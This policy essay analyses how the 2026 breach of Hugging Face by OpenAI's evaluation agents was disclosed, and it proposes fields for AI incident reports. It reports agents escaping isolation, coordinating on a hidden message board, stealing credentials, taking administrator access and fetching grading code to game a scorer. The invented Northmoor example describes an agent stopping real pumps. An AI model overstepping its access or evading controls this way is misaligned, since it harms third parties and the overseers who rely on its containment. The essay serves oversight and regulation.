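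Hugging Face then went a little further than its evidence, writing that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anybody could download. Neither was right, because the agents came from OpenAI's own test, for which it had turned some safeguards off. Hugging Face had marked the answer as unknown, but the two possibilities it offered looked like a complete list. Readers would naturally have pictured a criminal attacker, and on 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred to "the attacker's agents".

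The notice also contained the phrase "no evidence", referring to tampering with public models and datasets, but Hugging Face did not explain how much of that material it had checked. It was more definite about the software it distributes, which it had "verified clean". This is consistent with OpenAI's August report that the agents altered a private code repository but the change never reached a release.

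On the question of customer data, OpenAI reported that agents had downloaded a private file from a user's account and copied rows from private datasets, including some of those rows into public datasets. Hugging Face had advised all its users on 16 July to replace their access keys "as a precaution". The advice proved sound, because the agents had used Hugging Face users' keys that were already exposed on the internet.

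### How two investigations found each other

When OpenAI read the notice, it did not realise that the agents described were its own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. OpenAI had no reason at that point to connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its investigators had found that the intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

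This exchange, which Willison calls a favourite detail of the story, shows what an unfinished investigation can achieve. Hugging Face could make the match without knowing the culprit, the number of agents or their motive, because it needed only a list of stolen credentials and somebody to answer OpenAI's message.

The public notice was only partly responsible for the match between the two incidents. OpenAI learned from it that there was an incident to compare with its own, but the notice did not list credentials, server names or accounts, and the companies made the match in private. OpenAI would presumably have reported the stolen credentials to Hugging Face even without seeing the notice.

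A more detailed notice might have let OpenAI start its investigation three days earlier, if Hugging Face already had the server name on 16 July and had published it or sent it to OpenAI. The public accounts don't show when Hugging Face found the name. Those days mattered because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster of computers there. But publicly naming another company's server can amount to accusing an innocent company if an attacker merely used its equipment. A private message would have avoided that risk.

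### From no number to about 700 agents

On 21 July OpenAI named two models but did not say how many agents were involved. Some of the press took the early accounts to mean that one or two agents had carried out the attack, but one model can run as thousands of agents at once. METR's later count added missing information rather than correcting an earlier figure.

The wording made the mistake easy to make. OpenAI introduced the incident by saying that Hugging Face had stopped "an AI agent", and Hugging Face's post-mortem on 27 July still used the singular, in a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. By then Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. But agents that share tools and stolen credentials can look like a single intruder to the victim, and OpenAI had the records that could tell them apart.

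Even with those records, the number depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Models involved | 2 |
| Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that OpenAI launched in these tests | Tens of thousands |

Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another left notes and files on the message board. METR identified the board's users mainly by searching the records of agent runs for its address. The search found 1,074 runs of the research prototype and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on a judgement about what counted as taking part, and METR notes that some agents may have joined only briefly.

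METR's figures also depended on repeated access. The investigators first visited OpenAI from 29 to 31 July and returned in early August. On both visits they worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this left their report incomplete, and on a third visit in mid-August they received almost 1,200 records chosen by the broader search. They also learned on that visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. They revised their drafts substantially before publication, so the published report makes the findings look more settled than they were during the investigation.

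### Several start dates and an unnamed company

Hugging Face's phrase "over a weekend" fairly described what it had seen. The main break-in ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Later accounts added earlier dates, each marking the start of something different.

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run first tried to get around the block on internet access |
| 12 May | An agent left the first note asking other agents for help |
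| 8 July | Agents in the ExploitGym tests reached the internet |
| 9 July | The first action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems |

If a form had asked both companies when the incident began, Hugging Face could correctly have answered 11 July, and OpenAI either 8 July or 8 May, depending on what each company counted as the start. An analyst comparing the answers would mistake the different starting points for a revision.

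Information about other victims came out more slowly. On 28 July OpenAI reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and "a few accounts" in other tests. It did not name the services. The cloud provider Modal publicly identified itself the same day. Willison (2026) quotes its technology chief telling Reuters that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

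In August OpenAI confirmed Modal's version of events, but it referred to another company only as "Organization 1". It also said the Modal customer's application needed no login, but in July it had attributed access to all four accounts to exposed credentials. It seems likely that the application was one of those four, because both descriptions mention a relay. If so, the July statement was slightly wrong, and OpenAI corrected it without pointing this out.

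### The motive

OpenAI was most confident about why the models had broken in, the point that most needed revising. On 21 July, two days after the alert, it wrote that they had done so "to obtain test solutions" and that "all evidence suggests" they were fixated on solving ExploitGym. It labelled its findings preliminary, but "all evidence" left little room for another explanation.

METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board on 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as writing that most did not attack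 "to get answer keys". OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

OpenAI partly accepted METR's explanation in its August summary. It agreed that most agents already had the answers and kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer, but it still called attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. The two explanations are partly compatible, because some agents did search for solutions in the first days. METR's explanation is better supported for the attack that followed, because the investigators had about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning.

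METR based its finding on records so long that the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They warn that these agents made mistakes, often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading, and could have been deceptive without the team noticing. OpenAI agrees that most of the attackers already had the answers, which makes an error on that central point less likely.

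The correction matters to anyone who runs such tests, because someone relying on the July explanation might have concentrated on hiding the answers, which most of these agents no longer needed. The August accounts point to impossible tasks instead. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 (of the test's 898) that none of its models had ever solved.

### What OpenAI had noticed earlier

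In its July post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The statement was accurate about activity on OpenAI's own systems, but it left out the dates, and a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the separate attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's later account, the alert about its own systems came on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

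The August report added warnings from before the attack, which were the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a software service in the test environment. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

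The published accounts do not establish whether the people who wrote the July post knew all this. OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. Still, the company had known about the administrator-level break-in for more than two weeks when it described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment".

Lack of knowledge less easily explains why OpenAI left out the message board at first. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to communicate. It did not mention any communication between agents in its post of 21 July or its updates a week later, but described it publicly in the Black Hat talk on 5 August. Anyone trying to judge how dangerous the incident was would have wanted to know that supposedly isolated agents had been working together.

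The July post was arguably misleading on this point because it left out an important fact that OpenAI's responders apparently already had. But the case is weaker than the one against Cruise. OpenAI was not answering a regulator's questions, it promised further details, and it supplied this detail 15 days later without any known pressure from an authority. The August report may also describe the storage areas more clearly than the responders understood them at the time.

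METR's report cannot settle the matter. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on covered the agents' behaviour, not whether OpenAI had detected and handled the incident well. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. There is therefore an outside check on the numbers and the motive, but OpenAI is the only source for the dates on which it noticed things.

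OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ on how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote that they "should have".

### How OpenAI handled its corrections

On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem with OpenAI's brief update. Readers of the July post could have thought that OpenAI was about to release the model behind the attack. OpenAI corrected this damaging impression in the update, explaining that the "pre-release model" was a prototype for internal research and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in "exploiting Hugging Face".

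In August OpenAI disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to a service on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This did not contradict the sentence in the July update, because the model was not Astra and the activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. But the disclosure was new information for any reader who had taken that sentence as reassurance about the next generation of models.

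OpenAI dated its updates and placed them above the original post, which it left unchanged. This keeps the earlier account available, whereas the US health breach portal overwrites old figures. But it also leaves outdated statements unmarked. A later copy of the post links to the August findings at the top, while the text below still describes a "pre-release model" that broke in to get test solutions. A short note beside each outdated sentence would have fixed this.

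More details emerged after August. In the newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents used other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on its research computers, change test settings and retrieve private grading code. Retrieving grading code is consistent with METR's explanation of the motive, although METR investigated events only up to 13 July. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn its own statement about the motive by early December 2026.

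### The Medicare portal

Notice of a breach in Australia took much longer to reach the government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not receive notice until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

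At least two months therefore passed between the breach and the notice. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found evidence that its agents were involved, a week after the attack ended. We can't fairly compare the two delays without knowing when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. It may have reported promptly if it found out only in September, but if it knew in June or July, it withheld the news while publishing updates about Hugging Face.

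Hugging Face had also detected its intruder and begun investigating before OpenAI called. A victim that has noticed nothing has no list of stolen credentials to compare, and depends on the company whose agent broke in to tell it. Even a notice without a confirmed cause or a count of affected records would have let the Australian government start checking its logs, some of which may have been gone by September.

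## What to ask for in a first AI incident report, and what to leave for later

OpenAI and Hugging Face could choose what to publish about the July attack, but developers of the most capable models now also have legal duties to report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as US states that have enacted frontier AI laws with incident reporting. The European Union has two sets of rules. The state laws require very little in a first report, and none requires a second.

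### The legal texts as they stand in December 2026

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Under its reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office's reporting form has to include four items:

- the date of the incident
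- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of the model

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act has the same four items and the same 24-hour rule, but ordinary reports are due within 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). Illinois also chose 72 hours, in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois form must include all four items, but the sentence on what developers must disclose lists only the first three, so it is unclear whether they must answer the question about internal use.

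| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Later reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Optional | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Optional | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 72 hours | Optional | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 or 2 in serious cases | A complete report follows an incomplete one | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
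| EU code of practice (general-purpose models) | 2 to 15 days | Every four weeks, then a final report | 2 August 2025 for the underlying legal duty |

Under all three state laws, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report". The reporting sections do not require the developer to fill gaps or correct mistakes. They also do not require it to name the facts that are missing, as the SEC's instruction does.

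The state deadlines also run from different moments. Suppose an engineer has enough evidence on 4 June to believe that an incident has occurred, and a company committee confirms it on 12 June. In Illinois the report is due on 7 June. New York's 72 hours can run from the belief or from the formal determination, so the safe date there is also 7 June. In California the report is due on either 19 or 27 June, depending on whether the company "discovered" the incident on 4 or 12 June. The New York and Illinois wording is better because a company can't gain time by postponing the committee meeting.

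*Article 73* of the EU AI Act lets a company submit "an initial report that is incomplete, followed by a complete report" where it needs to do so to report on time. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* gives the deadline as normally 15 days, but ten after a death and two after a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but most companies will probably have nothing to report under it before December 2027. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, gave August 2026 as the start. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the provisions postponed by the July amendments, and Article 73 is not among them. However, Article 73 covers incidents involving high-risk systems,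 and the rules that define those systems and set their requirements were postponed. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models with systemic risk come under Article 55 instead, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. The EU's code of practice for these models sets deadlines by type of harm, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Developers then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

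A developer that reported an incident on day 2 and resolved it on day 70 would therefore have to file updates by days 30 and 58 and a final report by day 130, while California would require only one report.

### An incident below the threshold

No reporting form helps if the incident falls outside the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

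- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

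According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the two states use nearly the same definition. Gluck's summary adds "loss of property" to the item on loss of control. The Illinois text does not include those words, and a developer should check the statute itself before relying on the summary.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California held the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This makes sense for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody reported an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth kind does not require an injury, and OpenAI's agents did get around controls meant to isolate them. It is a matter of judgement whether they deceived OpenAI and whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

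OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would have covered the Hugging Face attack. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). That order did not change SB 53, and the legislature does not appear to have changed the law's reporting section since.

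The argument against a lower threshold is that minor reports would make the serious ones harder to find. Investors had this problem in early 2024, when companies reported immaterial cyber incidents under Item 1.05. NHTSA addressed it for automated driving systems by having companies report certain less serious crashes once a month. A state could likewise require monthly reports of AI incidents that injure nobody, and keep the 72-hour deadline for the rest.

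### Which fields to require at once

A developer can answer all four of California's questions without naming the model, saying whether the incident is over, or identifying anyone else it affected. The Office of Emergency Services could probably add questions, since the law lists what the form must include and does not rule out more. It is less clear that the state could penalise a developer for skipping the added questions.

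A first report should cover facts that the developer usually has on the first day and that others can use immediately. The cyber and vehicle records indicate fairly well which facts those are.

| Field | When to require it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and where it was running | At once | NHTSA could open its case on Tesla's FSD with four crash reports because it knew the system and the conditions in each |
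| What has stopped working, and whether the incident is over | At once | 17 of 26 companies told investors about disruption; only nine ever reported a material impact |
| Other organisations reached, and the accounts or passwords involved | At once | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their two investigations through stolen credentials |
| Harm alleged so far | At once, with "unknown" allowed | Three quarters of early Level 2 crashes had no injury severity |
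| Number of agents, people or records | Later, or as an estimate | Change Healthcare gave its last figure 377 days after its first report |
| Cause | Later | NHTSA needed 17 months to narrow down the suspected defect in FSD |
| The model's motive | Later | OpenAI partly revised its explanation within five weeks |
| Cost | Later | 13% of one company's own security records had an entry |

The Commission's questions to developers suggest another field, the places affected. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A developer should be able to name the affected places it knows about in a first report, though none of the state laws expressly requires this.

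Every extra question takes time from people who are still dealing with the incident, and the US financial trade associations would make the same complaint here as they do about Item 1.05. The form itself need not take long, since NHTSA estimates about two hours for a crash report. Legal review may take much longer, particularly of the developer's explanation of why the incident qualifies, which is the one difficult question already on the state forms. That explanation involves a judgement similar to the one about materiality that AT&T and the SEC staff argued about for weeks. A developer should be able to answer with "we have reason to believe", which is all that New York and Illinois require before the clock starts.

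### Separate answers for separate gaps

A required question does not need a required value. The US health breach portal shows what happens when a form confuses the two, because organisations enter 500 when they have not counted. A first AI report could avoid this with four possible answers to each question:

- **Known**: the developer has evidence and can name it.
- **Estimate**: the developer gives a range and says how it arrived at it.
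- **Unknown**: the developer has looked and does not have the answer.
- **Not yet examined**: the developer has not looked, or has looked at only part of the evidence.

The form that Sidhu and colleagues propose already has the first three. The fourth matters because a regulator should react to it differently. Asking again next week is pointless if a developer has searched all its logs and still can't tell which files an agent copied, but a phone call may be useful if the developer hasn't opened the logs.

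The European data protection authorities' draft template separates answers still to come from answers that nobody can find, but it does not show how much work the controller has done. A regulator most needs this information when an AI agent may still have working passwords.

A company might leave a question marked "not yet examined" for months. Asking for the date by which it expects to look would solve much of that problem. Lawyers may also dislike the label because it reads like an admission that the company was slow. This is harder to fix, although the state laws help a little by exempting incident reports from public records requests.

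### Sources and confidence

Filers should name the source of each uncertain answer. Choosing from a short list seems better than free text, because NHTSA had trouble with Tesla's vague descriptions of its sources. The list could include the developer's logs, the model's written reasoning, an employee's account, another organisation's account and a news report.

The model's written reasoning needs its own entry on the list. It is a useful source, but it is the model's account of its own behaviour, so readers should know when an explanation relies on it.

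A confidence rating is worth asking for only on the points where companies have tended to guess too early: who or what was responsible, the cause, the motive and the size of the incident. UnitedHealth's suspicion that a nation state was involved would have done less harm if the company had labeled it "low confidence". When OpenAI wrote "all evidence suggests", it in effect gave a high confidence rating to an explanation it later qualified.

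One objection is that a cautious lawyer will write "low" every time. None of the cyber or vehicle rules requires such a rating, so there is no record of how companies would use one. A regulator could find out fairly easily by comparing how often developers later replace claims rated "high" and claims rated "low". If they replace five of 100 "high" claims and 30 of 100 "low" claims, the ratings are useful. If they replace 15 of 100 in each group, the regulator should drop the question.

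### Updates triggered by facts or by dates

The state laws make amending a report optional, which is the weakest part of these rules. The other rules require updates in two ways, each with its own failings: NHTSA and the SEC require them when a company learns certain new facts, while the EU code of practice requires them by set dates.

If a company has to update its report only when it learns new facts, somebody there must notice that a fact is new. Outsiders also can't check whether the company complied if it leaves out the date on which it learned the fact, as companies do in their amended SEC filings. Requiring updates on fixed dates produces unnecessary reports. By NHTSA's estimates of how many crash reports need updating, a compulsory second report would add nothing important more than nine times out of ten.

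AI incidents are likely to need updates more often than crashes, because a developer usually keeps investigating its own model, while a car manufacturer doesn't have to investigate further. So it makes sense to use both methods. When a developer learned a new fact about any field required in the first report, it would report the fact within four business days, the period the SEC allows, and give the date it learned it. It would also review the whole report after 30 days and again after 90. The 30-day review would match the usual interval between SEC filings, though even the 90-day review would be too early for some answers, such as Change Healthcare's count. A final report should follow when the investigation ends.

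Cruise's ten-day report shows that asking colleagues for updates is not enough. A better review would check whether each answer on the form is still true.

### Keeping every version

Each update should be a complete new version with the old one still attached, as in NHTSA's system. Overwriting old answers, as the US health breach portal does, can make the record misleading.

The form also needs a field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last. The draft GDPR template has one. The AI Act has companies report in stages, and act legal remarks that one would therefore expect such a field in the Act's reporting template, which suggests that the template lacks it.

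Keeping everything poses a security risk, because an archive of reports about unreleased models, with details of how the models got around their controls, would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. SB 53 already requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports related to internal use to staff who need them. Regulators could also store technical traces separately from the rest of the report, since traces are the most dangerous part of an old version and the least useful to a researcher.

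### Protection for honest mistakes

A developer should not face a penalty for an estimate that it labeled as one and corrected promptly. The AI laws only partly provide this protection. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements "made in good faith" and reasonable under the circumstances. The section on incident reports has no such exemption.

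The penalties also push developers towards short reports. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi and colleagues. A date, a reason and two vague sentences would probably count as a report, so a careful lawyer will see no obvious penalty for saying very little and an uncertain risk in saying too much.

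Under EU law, the Commission's AI Office can request information about certain AI systems it supervises, either informally or by formal decision. According to Osborne Clarke, the office must warn companies about fines for incorrect or misleading answers in both cases, but about fines for incomplete answers only when it makes a formal decision. A company therefore risks a fine for an incomplete answer only once the office has specified what it wants and by when. The same approach would suit first incident reports, because companies write them before anyone has asked them a precise question.

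The protection must not be so broad that a company in Cruise's position could claim it. To qualify, a developer should have to keep a dated log of what its investigators knew, so that a regulator can check whether they already knew something the report left out. Keeping the log adds work during an emergency, but far less than reconstructing the history a year later.

### A one-page example

The developer, the model and the incident below are invented. Northmoor AI was testing agents on a simulated cooling system when one agent found a real password. The contractor called Northmoor at 9:15 a.m. on 3 March 2027. Northmoor checked its logs and confirmed the contractor's account within minutes, so the report was due in Illinois by about 9:15 a.m. on 6 March.

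| Field | Answer | Status | Source or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | First report, version 1; filed 5 March 2027, 4 p.m. | Incomplete | Review due by 4 April |
| Developer and contact | Northmoor AI; incident manager, with a 24-hour telephone number | Known | |
| Time of incident | 2 March, 10:40 p.m. | Known | Contractor's pump log |
| Time Northmoor learned of it | 3 March, 9:15 a.m. | Known | Contractor's call |
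| Model and use | NM-7, unreleased; internal test | Known | Test records |
| Why it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model, with one person injured | Known | High confidence; agent log |
| What happened | An agent used a real password and stopped two pumps at a contractor's data centre in Illinois. A technician scalded a hand while restarting them. | Known | Agent log; contractor's account |
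| Is it over? | Yes. Northmoor stopped the test at 9:40 a.m. on 3 March, and the contractor changed the password. | Known | Test records; contractor |
| Harm alleged so far | One scalded hand | Known | Contractor's account; no medical record |
| Other organisations reached | None found in 40 of 310 test runs | Not yet examined | Search ends 12 March |
| Traces to search for | One internet address and one account name | Known | Contractor has both |
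| Number of agents | 3 to 8 | Estimate | Medium confidence; three used the password and five more opened the file containing it |
| Earlier warnings | One alert on 26 February, which staff closed | Known | Alert log |
| Who put the password in the file | No answer | Unknown | Staff checked the file's history, which names no author |
| Why the agent stopped the pumps | No answer | Not yet examined | Review of its reasoning ends 26 March |

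The rows for the time, the model's use, the reason and the description cover everything that California, New York and Illinois require. The other rows are there because somebody could act on the information in them. For example, the contractor can search its systems for the address, and the regulator can ask on 12 March whether the agents reached anyone else.

Two rows are easy to leave out. One is the early warning that staff dismissed, which is embarrassing and was among the last facts OpenAI published. The other is the agent's motive, which is tempting to guess at because an empty answer looks weak to a public relations department. Northmoor would look worse if it wrote that the agent had simply misunderstood its task and then had to withdraw the claim.

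If Northmoor learns on 16 March that 11 agents used the password, its next version is due by 22 March under the four-day rule proposed above. That version would replace "3 to 8" with "11", give 16 March as the date of discovery, and repeat every other answer. An analyst would count this as a replaced estimate and would also see that Northmoor's range was too narrow, which would help in judging the next range the company gives.

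The invented Northmoor incident fits the form better than a real one will, because it begins at a definite minute and has one victim, who called. If OpenAI had filled in the form on 21 July, it would have had to choose between several start dates and would probably have marked more of the page "not yet examined".

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers often have much better evidence than car manufacturers. A Level 2 car may send its manufacturer little more than an air bag signal. An AI developer can have a record of every command an agent ran, along with its written reasoning, and can search those records to count the agents involved, as METR did. This is a reason to ask AI developers for more on the first day than NHTSA asks of car companies, at least about what a model did and when.

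The advantage is smaller for models that run outside the developer's own systems. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no logs of what other people's copies do, and would have to rely on users to report incidents, like a manufacturer that waits for customers to call.

Large logs are also hard to read in full, a problem crash investigators rarely have. METR needed AI agents to read its records, and revised its findings as it received a wider selection of them. A field marked "known" after three days may be based on only the small part of the evidence that someone has read, so the example gives the number of test runs that staff had checked.

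Cause and motive are harder to establish for AI incidents than for cyber or vehicle incidents. Investigators of a cyberattack may never learn who was responsible, but they can usually assume the attacker wanted money or secrets, and a car has no motive to establish. An AI agent may act on a mistaken belief about its task, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and its written reasoning may leave out part of the explanation. That reasoning could also become less useful as evidence. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked developers about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Early AI reports are therefore likely to describe what happened better than they explain why.

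Outsiders are also less likely to notice an AI incident than a car crash. A crash leaves damaged cars and records from police, insurers and lawyers, which NHTSA can compare with the manufacturer's reports. If a model deceives its developer during internal use, people outside the company may not see it. All three state laws let members of the public file reports, but that helps little with events they can't observe. Regulators will therefore depend more on AI developers' honesty than NHTSA depends on manufacturers', which strengthens the case for requiring a log.

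### No filings to study yet

The recommendations above rest on cyber and vehicle evidence because there is no body of AI filings to test them on. California, New York and Illinois exempt critical safety incident reports from their public records laws. The best-documented incident of 2026 did not qualify for a report in California, so even the state's own files might not contain one.

If a first report is confidential, a developer can include an internet address or describe an unrepaired weakness without helping an attacker, and can admit that it has not checked something without alarming customers. But the information may not go beyond government. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention companies that the same model might have reached. A developer should tell those companies directly, and the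 form should ask whether it has.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. California's yearly reports could show whether it does if they included how many first incident reports left each field open and how many of those gaps developers filled within 90 days.

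Such figures would need many more reports than California is likely to receive soon. NHTSA expects over 9,000 first reports of crashes a year. If California received four reports, a table showing that one involved stolen model weights might identify the developer, and a fill rate based on so few reports would be of little use. At the current threshold, the first yearly report may have no incidents to count.
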